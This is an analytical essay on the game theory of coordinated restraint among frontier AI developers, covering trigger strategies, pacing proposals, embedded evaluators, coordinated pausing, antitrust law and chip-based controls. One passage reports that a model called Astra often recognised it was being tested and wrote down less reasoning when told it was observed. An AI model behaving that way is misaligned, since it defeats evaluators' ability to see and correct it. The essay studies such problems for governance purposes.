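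The ratification rule is a provision point that applies on a single day, while the compliance rule applies in every period. If either country goes back to polluting, the compliance rule ends the clean-up altogether, so each country is pivotal again in every period.

A trigger strategy makes each of the five developers pivotal, because the others will resume if one of them does. They were also pivotal in the laboratory example, where the price required all five payments. But a developer that resumes secretly is not pivotal until the others find out. If they found out at once, it would gain nothing by resuming, and the game would be the same as the laboratory game.

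For the threat of punishment to sustain restraint, the others have to react to what a party does rather than wait for the good to fail. Wang and Zudenkova's *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (2014) studies a group whose members see only whether somebody has supplied a good in each period. Any one member can supply it, but some are temporarily unable to. A member that shirks therefore sets off the punishment only if nobody else was able to contribute. If each member is able half the time, a shirker's chance of being punished is 1 in 16 in a group of five and 1 in 512 in a group of ten. These odds don't apply directly to restraint, which needs every developer to take part. But developers that waited for a catastrophe before reacting would have a similar problem, because most breaches would not cause one and would go unpunished.

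### Whether the others would carry out the threat

According to Barrett, a punishment has to be both severe and credible. It is severe if a party does better by cooperating than by breaching and being punished. It is credible if the others do better by imposing it than by leaving the breach unpunished. The two requirements conflict because developers that punish a breach by starting a race also hurt themselves.

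An endless race is the most severe punishment possible in this example, but the developers would have good reason to call it off, because they would be getting 0 forever when they could agree to start again and get 6. Barrett (1998) assumes that diplomats meet face to face and can exploit any joint gains, which they can also do after a breach. If the parties always forgave a breach at once, the breacher would lose nothing by it.

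A temporary race may be enough. Suppose the five go back to restraint after a fixed spell of racing, and δ is again 0.9:

| Periods until the others find the breach | Value of the breach up to then | Periods of racing needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 5 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 21 |
| 9 | 61.3 | No length is enough |

Each of the other developers loses 6 in every period of racing, so slow discovery makes the threat harder to believe and the breach more profitable. In frontier AI, five companies also can't count on ending a race after 21 periods, because one of them may by then have built the system they were afraid of.

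The threat is also weaker in larger groups. If one of two parties resumes, the other does better to resume too than to abstain alone. If one of five resumes, the other four may prefer to keep abstaining without it. In the example, they would still be getting 6 each because the breach has not yet brought on the danger, and they would lose that by racing. The assumption that the danger is delayed, which makes cheating attractive, therefore also gives the others less reason to punish it. The four have a reason to resume only if the breach will soon leave them worse off than a race would, either because the breacher is pulling ahead or because the danger is returning. Barrett again points to Kyoto, which other countries went on to implement after the United States stayed out.

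Patient players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. This result, known as the folk theorem, assumes that the players can't renegotiate. Barrett reports in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that if they can, the theorem holds for two players but not for larger groups, which may have to settle for partial cooperation. That is a reason to prefer an agreement between two governments, each answerable for its own companies, to one among five developers.

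Barrett is more optimistic about cheating by members. He argues that a treaty strong enough to keep countries from staying out will also deter cheating without further measures, because the most a cheat can do is behave like a country that never joined. This seems right for breaches that everyone can see. A developer that leaves openly gets a payoff of 10 for at most one period, so a discount factor of 0.4 is enough to keep it in. But if it can hide its breach for eight periods, the discount factor must be at least 0.89. For AI, secret cheating may therefore be much harder to prevent than open withdrawal.

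### Two conclusions that sceptics draw

The five developers can abstain even though they face a prisoner's dilemma in every period, as long as they are patient, find breaches quickly and believe one another's threats. Restraint would be infeasible if they chose only once and nobody could enforce a promise. Some people conclude that it is infeasible because they see a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute's objection to a unilateral moratorium and the Tech Trenches complaint that a conditional pledge never has to be kept both lean toward this conclusion. To support it, someone has to show that at least one of the three conditions for repeated restraint fails. That may well be possible, but it takes evidence about inspection and politics, which can't be inferred from the order of the payoffs.

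Others conclude that restraint needs enforcement, an idea that goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes. As The Anarchist Library's *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* explains, he thought that everyone would prefer the peace that mutual restraint brings, but that without a state no individual has an incentive to practise it. Companies in the same country are subject to a state that can fine them. In the five-developer example, a fine with an expected cost of more than 4 a period would remove the temptation to cheat, however impatient the developers were.

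No authority can fine the United States or China in this way, so Barrett insists that treaties have to be self-enforcing. His best example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. When Russia was about to break its obligations, they signaled that it might face the same restrictions, and Barrett says this worked. The threat was credible because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Anomaly adds that the chemicals had fairly cheap and effective substitutes. A developer that gives up training stronger models has no comparable substitute.

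AI Impacts also suggests that, without a world government, a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons might restrain states. No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, even in wars where one would have brought a military advantage. A government thinking of using one has to weigh the damage to its reputation and the risk that others will follow. AI Impacts thinks the taboo arose partly from a shared understanding of how serious nuclear war would be, and that AI might come to inspire a similar one. However, the comparison is weak on secrecy, because a training run might go unnoticed, while everybody would know about a nuclear strike.

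Partial enforcement can even do harm. İriş studies groups that enforce a minimum contribution and rely on repeated play for anything above it. The minimum limits how much a player can save by cheating, but it also makes a breakdown of cooperation less painful. In the cases İriş works through, which all involve identical players, the second effect always outweighs the first. Suppose a law imposes modest safety rules on the five developers, which reduce the gain from a breach from 10 to 9 and raise the value of a race from 0 to 2. The lowest discount factor at which abstaining is worthwhile then rises from 0.40 to 0.43. A law that imposed the full limit would avoid this problem because it would leave nothing to voluntary cooperation.

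### Why agreeing on a start still matters

Supporters of a threshold can reasonably reply that repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't bring it about. Racing in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are, because a developer that abstains alone loses 4, gains no safety and doesn't change what the others do. There are many other equilibria. If δ is 0.9, for example, the five could alternate between abstaining and racing, and none would gain by deviating. Measured from the start of an abstaining period, alternating would be worth 31.6 to each developer, little more than half the value of steady restraint.

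In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) model international cooperation as a repeated game and find infinitely many equilibria that are better for the states than repeating what they would do in a single round. They regard the choice among these equilibria as no less important than the payoffs. For AI developers, that choice includes when restraint begins, what counts as a breach, and how long the others will race in response. Patient developers with good inspectors would still have to settle these terms.

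Barrett accepts part of this. He notes that joining a treaty can resemble coordination even when the problem the treaty addresses is a prisoner's dilemma. If members impose trade sanctions on outsiders, each country will want to join once enough others have, but it still has to bear the cost of supplying the good after it joins. He criticises writers who notice only the coordination and conclude that free riding hardly matters.

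Somebody also has to set the terms, and in Stone and colleagues' model the largest state does so by choosing who should contribute and how much. A dominant leader picks a small group and asks a lot of each member, while a weaker one picks a larger group and asks less. The leader can also invest in institutions, which in the model speed up the game so that states identify and respond to breaches sooner. In the five-developer example, cutting the time it takes to discover a breach from nine periods to eight would be enough to make abstaining worthwhile, but the developers would have to build the inspection system before any of them could rely on it.

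## The view that thresholds suit the start and the inspection system, but not the abstaining

Developers have to abstain for as long as the danger lasts, but some of the work that makes this possible happens once. They have to agree on a day to stop, and they need inspectors, instruments and rules before they can trust one another. Both jobs take a minimum of joint effort at one time, much like paying for a bridge. So developers could use a threshold to begin restraint and set up inspections, then rely on something else, such as trigger strategies or the law, to keep everyone abstaining.

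The case for dividing the problem this way is strongest for verification. An inspectorate has a price, and an organiser can hold the money and return it if too few parties pay. Parties can also want inspectors without agreeing on what the inspectors should enforce. A developer that would never sign a pledge to stop may still pay for the ability to stop later, in case it is wrong about the danger. Once at work, inspectors detect breaches sooner and make them less profitable.

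A threshold suits the start of restraint, as it suited the dike, because nobody wants to go first. But even after enough developers sign, each is still free to resume dangerous development the next day.

Some writers defend parts of this view. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes preparing for a later intervention from intervening now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare for a slowdown before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. Amodei thinks a company can admit inspectors by itself but cannot limit the pace of development without the others. The comparison with provision points, and the claim that it doesn't cover abstaining, are inferences from these proposals.

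### A letter that asks for tools

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026, says that society may need the option to buy time and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it does not ask anyone to pause.

One version of the letter has 1,171 signatories, and Fist and Khan put the number at more than 1,300. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

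Some signatories had doubts, which The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects from their published comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

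Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, while Amodei considers a pause undesirable. Both could sign because the request was for tools. This is good evidence that tools attract a broader coalition than abstention would, but much weaker evidence that the coalition would contribute to them, since the signatories promised neither money nor access to their companies.

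### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

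Amodei described a range of possible international agreements, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists from the easiest to the hardest:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons;
2. testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves;
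4. "full pacing", or even a pause, with governments substantially limiting the overall rate of development.

### Why a speed limit makes restraint a matter of degree

Developers can slow down by any amount, whereas a town either has a bridge or doesn't. Suppose each of the five developers still loses 4 a period by slowing down, but each one that slows down now adds 2 to everybody's safety, including its own. If all five slow down, each still gets 10 − 4 = 6. No developer is pivotal any more, and one that drops out gives up 2 in safety but saves 4. It therefore gains by dropping out whatever the others do, even if they notice at once, unless they punish it.

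On the other hand, the other developers still gain from abstaining if one leaves. The remaining four would get 4 each, and if a second left, the remaining three would get 2 each. If safety required all five, four developers that kept abstaining without the fifth would each lose 4.

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. If he is right, the first part of a slowdown may need no agreement at all. In the example, a developer that makes a quarter of a full slowdown loses 1 and gains 0.5 in safety, so it wouldn't slow down alone. If it lost only 0.4, it would. Free riding would then be a problem only for the deeper cuts. Amodei also says, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over them.

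In November he proposed a specific speed limit, a law under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing this wait to a control rod, the part that slows a nuclear reactor. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he is worried about. The 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would then total 84 days, and the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The law might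 just about provide the lower end of that, but Anthropic's experiment would fall far short. These totals are upper limits, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

Nobody knows how many days would be enough, so a pledge has no obvious provision point. A rate of progress is also hard to observe. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A waiting period seems easier to check than a rate, at least for an evaluator inside the company who can see when training ended and which models the researchers are using.

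### What existed by December 2026

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

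OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. But by December, thezvi thought neither company was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect.

Companies have made less progress on common rules. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared standard for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with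 China for reporting incidents.

The companies had no common limit on the pace of development, and Amodei was still asking Congress for one on 30 November. Anthropic had decided on its own to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will also decide in January whether to extend the delay.

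Inspection has therefore advanced further than agreed restraint, as the three-part view implies. But Anthropic didn't wait for a minimum number of companies to join before it let METR in. Evaluators at one company are useful even if its rivals have none, so this kind of inspection has no provision point. The bridge is a better comparison for things that no company can supply alone, such as an inspectorate that works in both the United States and China, which nobody has built.

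### Inspection also needs upkeep

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies a permanent cost. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

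Even modest running costs can add up to more than the cost of construction. Suppose the five developers' testing laboratory costs each of them 4 to build and another 0.5 a period to staff. With a discount factor of 0.9, staffing it indefinitely costs each developer the equivalent of 5 today. A pledge drive that raises only the construction money therefore leaves more than half of the total cost unfunded.

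The tests can also become less reliable over time. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. This matters most for agreements that depend on how dangerous a model is. Inspectors who only have to check whether a company is training anything at all could still do so.

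Companies can also narrow the access they give. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that until companies settle and publish their commitments, independent auditing remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure.

Still, continued access is probably easier to secure than continued abstention, because evaluators know at once when a company locks them out. Expelling them is an open departure, which was much easier to deter in the repeated game than a hidden breach. Redacting a little more each month is harder to notice from outside, so METR's right to complain in public is valuable.

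### A pause that can happen again and again

Joining an agreement once and abstaining repeatedly are easiest to tell apart in an older proposal. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out a standing rule for frontier developers:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
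3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, which take the same steps with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The rule applies "whenever, and each time" a model fails, which Alaga and Schuett describe as one of the main differences from a general moratorium. Its thresholds measure danger and safety, not the number of contributors. Developers could use a provision point to bring the scheme into force, for example by agreeing that it binds nobody until five have joined. They would then have to honour every pause that followed.

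Keeping a promise several times is harder than keeping it once. If each of five developers is 95 per cent likely to honour any given pause, and each decision is independent, there is a 77 per cent chance that all five honour the first pause and a 36 per cent chance that all five honour four in a row.

Sharing the pause does give a developer less reason to hide a failed test. A developer that paused alone would lose ground to its rivals, but under the scheme its rivals pause too, so it loses less by reporting the result. This works only if the rivals' models count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett don't define similarity. A rival that is slightly behind, or that uses a different design, might be able to keep going and catch up.

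They also leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail. A low bar would often stop development, and a high one might miss dangerous models. They cite an expert survey with 51 respondents, in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That agreement does little to settle which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

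Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests because testing takes time. They suggest detecting this by protecting whistleblowers or by giving a third party the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. These arrangements would also have to continue between pauses, because a developer that skips the tests won't trigger a pause.

### Starting depends on what comes afterwards

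Dividing the problem into three has a weakness even where a threshold fits well. Suppose each developer loses 20 at the outset by stopping, perhaps in cancelled training runs, and then gains the usual 6 per period of restraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, three periods of restraint are worth 16.3 today and four are worth 20.6. A developer that expects restraint to collapse after three periods won't sign, even if it is certain all the others will.

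A threshold pledge can remove the fear that others won't begin to abstain, but not the fear that they won't continue. This is a good reason to set up inspection before asking anyone to abstain, although restraint would then start later.

### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes it hard to put all three parts in one contract, because a joint pause looks like an agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains how the risk varies across the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe:

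| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | A commitment to one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with the auditor | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one developer's failed test still limits the others' output |
| Law | A legal duty | Largely disappears |

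The terms that would make a pause last, such as commitments and penalties, also make it legally risky. A company that pauses alone escapes this risk only because it has promised its rivals nothing, so they can't count on the pause continuing.

Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In a case that Felstead describes, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. A court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic, but Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to take that risk, since losing could mean paying triple damages.

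The law is more tolerant of inspection. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors. It also says courts will probably view companies more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research but set their own development timelines than if they agree to slow down together. Existing exemptions, including one for cooperative research, give only partial protection.

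This doesn't fit the three-part division well. A threshold suits an assurance contract for starting a pause, but the contract is itself an agreement to stop, so it is legally closer to the abstaining than to the inspection system. The researchers' pledge described earlier might be in a different legal position, because employees rather than companies would sign it, but Felstead's analysis concerns agreements between companies.

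Amodei has suggested that the government mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would then write the rules for everyone. He has a point, since a limit on progress could also protect the current leaders from competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. A company can indeed work with evaluators and delay its own work without either, but this doesn't explain how competitors could lawfully bind one another to a common limit.

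## What changes when contributions can be withdrawn

Even if competitors found a lawful way to begin a pause together, each could still resume development, whereas contributors to a bridge can't withdraw their share once it is built.

Suppose the five developers' shared laboratory brings each of them 1 a period, which is worth 10 today if δ is 0.9. Any developer can take back its 4 at any time, but doing so closes the laboratory and leaves the other four with nothing. A developer that trusts the others will stay, because 10 is more than 4. The threshold therefore gives the good some protection, since everyone is pivotal. But a developer does better to leave today if it thinks the chance that one of the other four will pull out is above about 17 per cent a period, or roughly 4.5 per cent for each of them. If contributions couldn't be withdrawn, the developers could stop worrying about one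 another once they had all paid.

### Goods that people build up over time

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014), in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, analyse a public good that people build up gradually. Each period, everyone divides their income between private spending and a common stock, and everyone benefits from the whole stock for as long as it lasts. If nobody can withdraw contributions, the highest level at which the stock can settle approaches the efficient level as people become more patient. If people can withdraw them, the stock can still settle at a range of inefficient levels, however patient they are.

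In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) ran a laboratory test of a version simple enough to work out by hand. Each person keeps some tokens and also receives 4√g per period, where g is the size of the stock. One more token in the stock raises each person's income by about 2/√g in every period it stays there. The discount factor is 0.75.

- If nobody can withdraw, the token goes on paying for ever. It is worth (2/√g)/(1 − 0.75), or 8/√g, to the person who gives it. People stop giving once that falls to 1, which happens at a stock of 64.
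- If people can withdraw, they take out anything above the level at which they expect the stock to settle. In a group of n, the giver gets back only 1/n of the token in the next period, so the token is worth 2/√g + 0.75/n. That falls to 1 at a stock of 7.1 in a group of three and 5.5 in a group of five.
- A planner who counted the benefit to everyone would go on to 576 for three people and 1,600 for five.

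People who fear withdrawals give less from the beginning, so the stock stays small even if nobody takes anything out. In an earlier version of the theory, *The Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012), contributors worry that others will respond to a contribution by giving less, and may even take it for themselves.

All this assumes that people look only at the present size of the stock. If they also respond to how others have behaved, the comparison can turn round. Members who are able to withdraw can use a trigger strategy, threatening to run the stock down if anybody cheats. Members who can't withdraw can only stop adding to it, and the cheat goes on enjoying what is already there. With the laboratory's numbers, Battaglini and colleagues calculate that the threat could sustain a stock of 520 in groups of three, not far from the ideal 576. For groups of five their inequality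 gives about 1,330 out of 1,600. (A footnote has 1,404, which looks like a slip.)

### What students did with a stock they could raid

Battaglini and colleagues tested these opposite predictions on 129 students at Caltech and Columbia, in groups of three or five. Each student received 20 tokens a period in the smaller groups and 16 in the larger ones. In half the sessions students could only add to the stock, while in the rest they could also take out up to an equal share of it. At the end of every period, everyone saw what each member had done. The experimenters then rolled a die that ended the match one time in four, giving the discount factor of 0.75. Students played ten matches, with new groups each time, and earned roughly $20 to $50.

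The table gives the median stock after about ten periods. The predictions are those for people who ignore the past.

| Could students withdraw? | Group size | Predicted stock | Observed stock | Efficient stock by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Yes | 5 | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| No | 3 | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| No | 5 | 42 | 350 | 800 |

When students could withdraw contributions, they did so in 28 per cent of all decisions in groups of three and 36 per cent in groups of five. These groups contributed generously at first and then drew down the stock they had built. In groups of five, the median stock fell from 67 after two periods to 34 after three and 22.5 after four. Practice didn't help them, whereas students who couldn't withdraw built larger stocks in their later matches than in their earlier ones.

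The result is evidence against relying on threats alone. The students could see every contribution at once and could retaliate, yet they ended with 2 or 3 per cent of what retaliation could in theory have sustained. They responded to one another, giving more when the group had just given more and less when contributions had been uneven. But a student who withdrew tokens to punish a shirker also hurt everybody else, and the withdrawal may have looked like greed to the others. Battaglini and colleagues classed 79 per cent of the students who couldn't withdraw as conditional cooperators, people who give more when others do, against 27 per cent of those who could. They say they have no good explanation for the gap.

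The results agree with the simpler prediction less closely than the table suggests, and the evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The prediction of 7 tokens for groups of three is the lowest in a range of equilibria that runs up to 64, and Battaglini and colleagues chose it for its mathematical properties.

The stock in the experiment also has no provision point. Each token adds a little to the benefit, so a student who withdraws some tokens loses only a little of it, whereas a developer that pulled out of the shared laboratory would lose all of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a speed limit than about a pause that fails unless everybody takes part.

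### Keeping a good and creating one

Most public goods experiments start with an empty pot that participants can add to. Restraint from dangerous AI development is closer to leaving a full pot alone, because the systems people fear don't exist yet. In *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) point out that cooperation often requires costly restraint to maintain something that already exists.

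Contributing to a shared pot and refraining from taking from it can carry identical incentives. Suppose four people each have 20 tokens and may put them in a pot that benefits everyone. In a second version, the pot starts with 80 tokens and each person may take out up to 20. Someone who leaves 10 of their 20 tokens in the pot has the same effect as someone who puts 10 in, so people who cared only about the payoffs would behave the same way in both versions.

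Across three series of experiments and some simulations, Gächter and colleagues found that low cooperation was systematically more likely when people had to maintain a public good than when they had to provide one. The main reason was that people maintaining a good were less inclined to repay others' cooperation with their own. According to *Higher levels of cooperation for provision than for maintenance of public goods* (2017), a news release on the study, maintenance produced fewer conditional cooperators and more people who never cooperated, whatever the others did.

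A fourth experiment found that punishment, by contrast, was stronger under maintenance. This is somewhat encouraging for restraint, because a trigger strategy depends on people's willingness to retaliate. Parties to restraint may feel less goodwill when others cooperate, and more anger when others defect, than people who have paid for something together.

Threshold goods can also be presented in two similar ways. An organiser can tell five people that each will gain 10 if at least three contribute, or give each of them 10 at the outset and take it away unless at least three contribute. *Public good provision and public bad prevention* (Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman, 1998) compared providing a threshold good with preventing a threshold bad over 20 rounds, in which each person either contributed or did not. The two tasks were strategically equivalent, and people behaved similarly in both for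 about five rounds. After that, their behaviour began to differ, and the differences grew. A short trial of a pause could miss an effect of this kind because it would end before the description began to affect the parties' behaviour.

### Asking only once

Tajika (2019), in *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game*, describes a field experiment by Kamdar and colleagues in which a charity sent letters asking for one gift and promising, "we will never ask for another donation again." The promise doubled the initial donation.

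Tajika proves a related result for threshold goods. Suppose a project costs 20 and two donors each value it at 15. If they can give as often as they like, both may give nothing forever, because a donor who put in 6 would expect the other to leave them to pay the remaining 14, for a net loss of 5. If each can give only once, a donor who puts in 6 cannot add more. The other must then pay 14 for something worth 15 or lose the project, so the second donor pays, and the first comes out 9 ahead. Each would like to go first, and in every equilibrium they complete the project in the first period.

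The proof requires at least as many periods as donors. Donors must also see one another's gifts and lose at least part of their money if the drive fails, so a full refund would undo the result. The result also depends on there being a threshold. Tajika notes that when each gift instead adds a little to the good, a one-gift rule lowers total giving, because the first donor can give very little and leave the rest to others.

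Unlike the charity, no organiser could honestly promise AI developers not to ask again. If the danger remains when a pause ends, somebody will have to ask them to keep abstaining. The researchers' pledge to stop for K months comes closest to such a promise. A fixed term may well persuade more people to sign, but Kamdar and colleagues' doubled figure is only for the first gift. A charity that keeps its promise gives up all later gifts, whereas restraint consists mostly of later contributions.

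### From students and donors to companies and states

The small stakes are an obvious objection to drawing lessons from these experiments, since a student who withdraws tokens risks a few dollars, while a company might be giving up a lead worth billions. But larger stakes make both restraint and cheating worth more, so it is hard to tell whether they make restraint more or less likely.

Other differences seem more important. The students couldn't talk, sign contracts or appeal to a court, and their matches lasted four periods on average. Governments and companies can do all three and expect to deal with one another for years, which should make cooperation easier. On the other hand, a developer may be able to hide a withdrawal, while the students saw every withdrawal immediately.

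The percentages therefore don't transfer to AI companies, and the 36 per cent figure doesn't predict how many would break a pause in a given quarter. The explanation that people put less into a fund others can empty transfers better, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to students. The findings on maintaining a good are less certain to carry over, because a government's analysts might notice that two descriptions have the same payoffs, although its officials and voters might still react to them differently.

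### Abstention is easier to undo than a capability

In the students' game, a group that had run down its stock could refill it, but AI developers may not be able to undo a lapse in restraint. A company can resume training whenever it has the chips, and the model it builds may then be impossible to recall. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *Part III* of a series on controls built into AI chips that a thief might need to compromise only one protected chip to extract a powerful model. They also describe ways to share a model irrevocably with other states. Once someone else has a copy, deleting the developer's own may not reduce the danger.

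A bridge is the opposite case. Contributors can't take their money out, but if the bridge collapses, the town can build another. Fisheries, one of the examples Battaglini and colleagues give, are somewhere in between, because over-harvesting can quickly undo decades of careful management but the fish may come back.

With δ at 0.9, lasting restraint was worth 60 to each of the five developers. Suppose that in every period there is a 5 per cent chance that some outside event, such as a change of government, breaks up the agreement and leaves them all with 0. If they can restore restraint in the next period, the agreement is still worth 57. If the breakdown is permanent, the agreement is worth only 39. The risk of permanent breakdown also makes the agreement harder to sustain, because the developers now behave as if their discount factor were 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. A secret breach is now worthwhile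 if it goes unnoticed for six periods, rather than the nine needed earlier. The risk of an accidental breakdown can therefore make deliberate cheating more attractive when the developers know that they couldn't repair the damage.

Some of what developers contribute during a pause is irreversible in a more useful way. When a company publishes safety research, its rivals keep the results even if the company resumes training the next day. By Battaglini and colleagues' reasoning, developers should be more willing to contribute such research than to abstain from training, which their rivals can exploit.

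### Restraint built into chips

If the power to withdraw is the problem, developers or states could give it up. Aarne and Petrie discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology that would add a second processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for and block forbidden uses.

Those two abilities lead to different kinds of agreement. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, states use the chips to prove that they are complying, but nothing stops them from breaking the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block violations. For example, they might block training above a certain amount of compute unless the model had passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the participating states, or a large share of them. A state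 with its own chip industry could still leave by making chips without the extra processor, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react.

The rules could also expire, perhaps every three months, and the chips would lock unless the participants had signed new ones. A failure to renew would then stop frontier training, whereas ordinary restraint ends when one party stops renewing it. Any signatory could shut down everybody's data centres by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules, though with only three signatories, two could still act together against the third.

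A binding ruleset makes abstention more like an irreversible contribution, so more states might be willing to abstain. A state that is behind in AI would have particular reason to value a promise that its rivals couldn't take back. However, the technology doesn't yet exist in a form that rival states would trust, and the agreement would also have to deal with powerful chips made without the technology. Aarne and Petrie add that it may be impossible to write rules that let a chip recognise every dangerous computation, because the harm often comes from what people do with the result.

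Hardware would also be better at preventing a new capability than at containing an existing one. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to compromise a large number of chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who closely examined one in every thousand new chips would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. Stealing a finished model may take only one compromised chip, which would have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting past the same check.

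### Why an easy exit can help

Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements are probably more stable when they are easier to leave. If a state can leave a verification-based agreement overnight, so can its rival, and a state that expects its rival to respond immediately has less to gain from cheating.

Their model has two powers. Continued restraint is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A breach starts a race once it is discovered, so the value of breaching first is the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the breacher's chance of winning. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If the rival responds fast enough to make the race even, a breach is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, which is less than the 1 from restraint. Breaching is better than restraint only if it raises the breacher's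 chance of winning above 74 per cent.

A ruleset could make that easier. A state that secretly found a way round the rules could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and the rivals might need a long time to remove the restrictions. A flaw in the software might lift the restrictions on very large numbers of chips at once.

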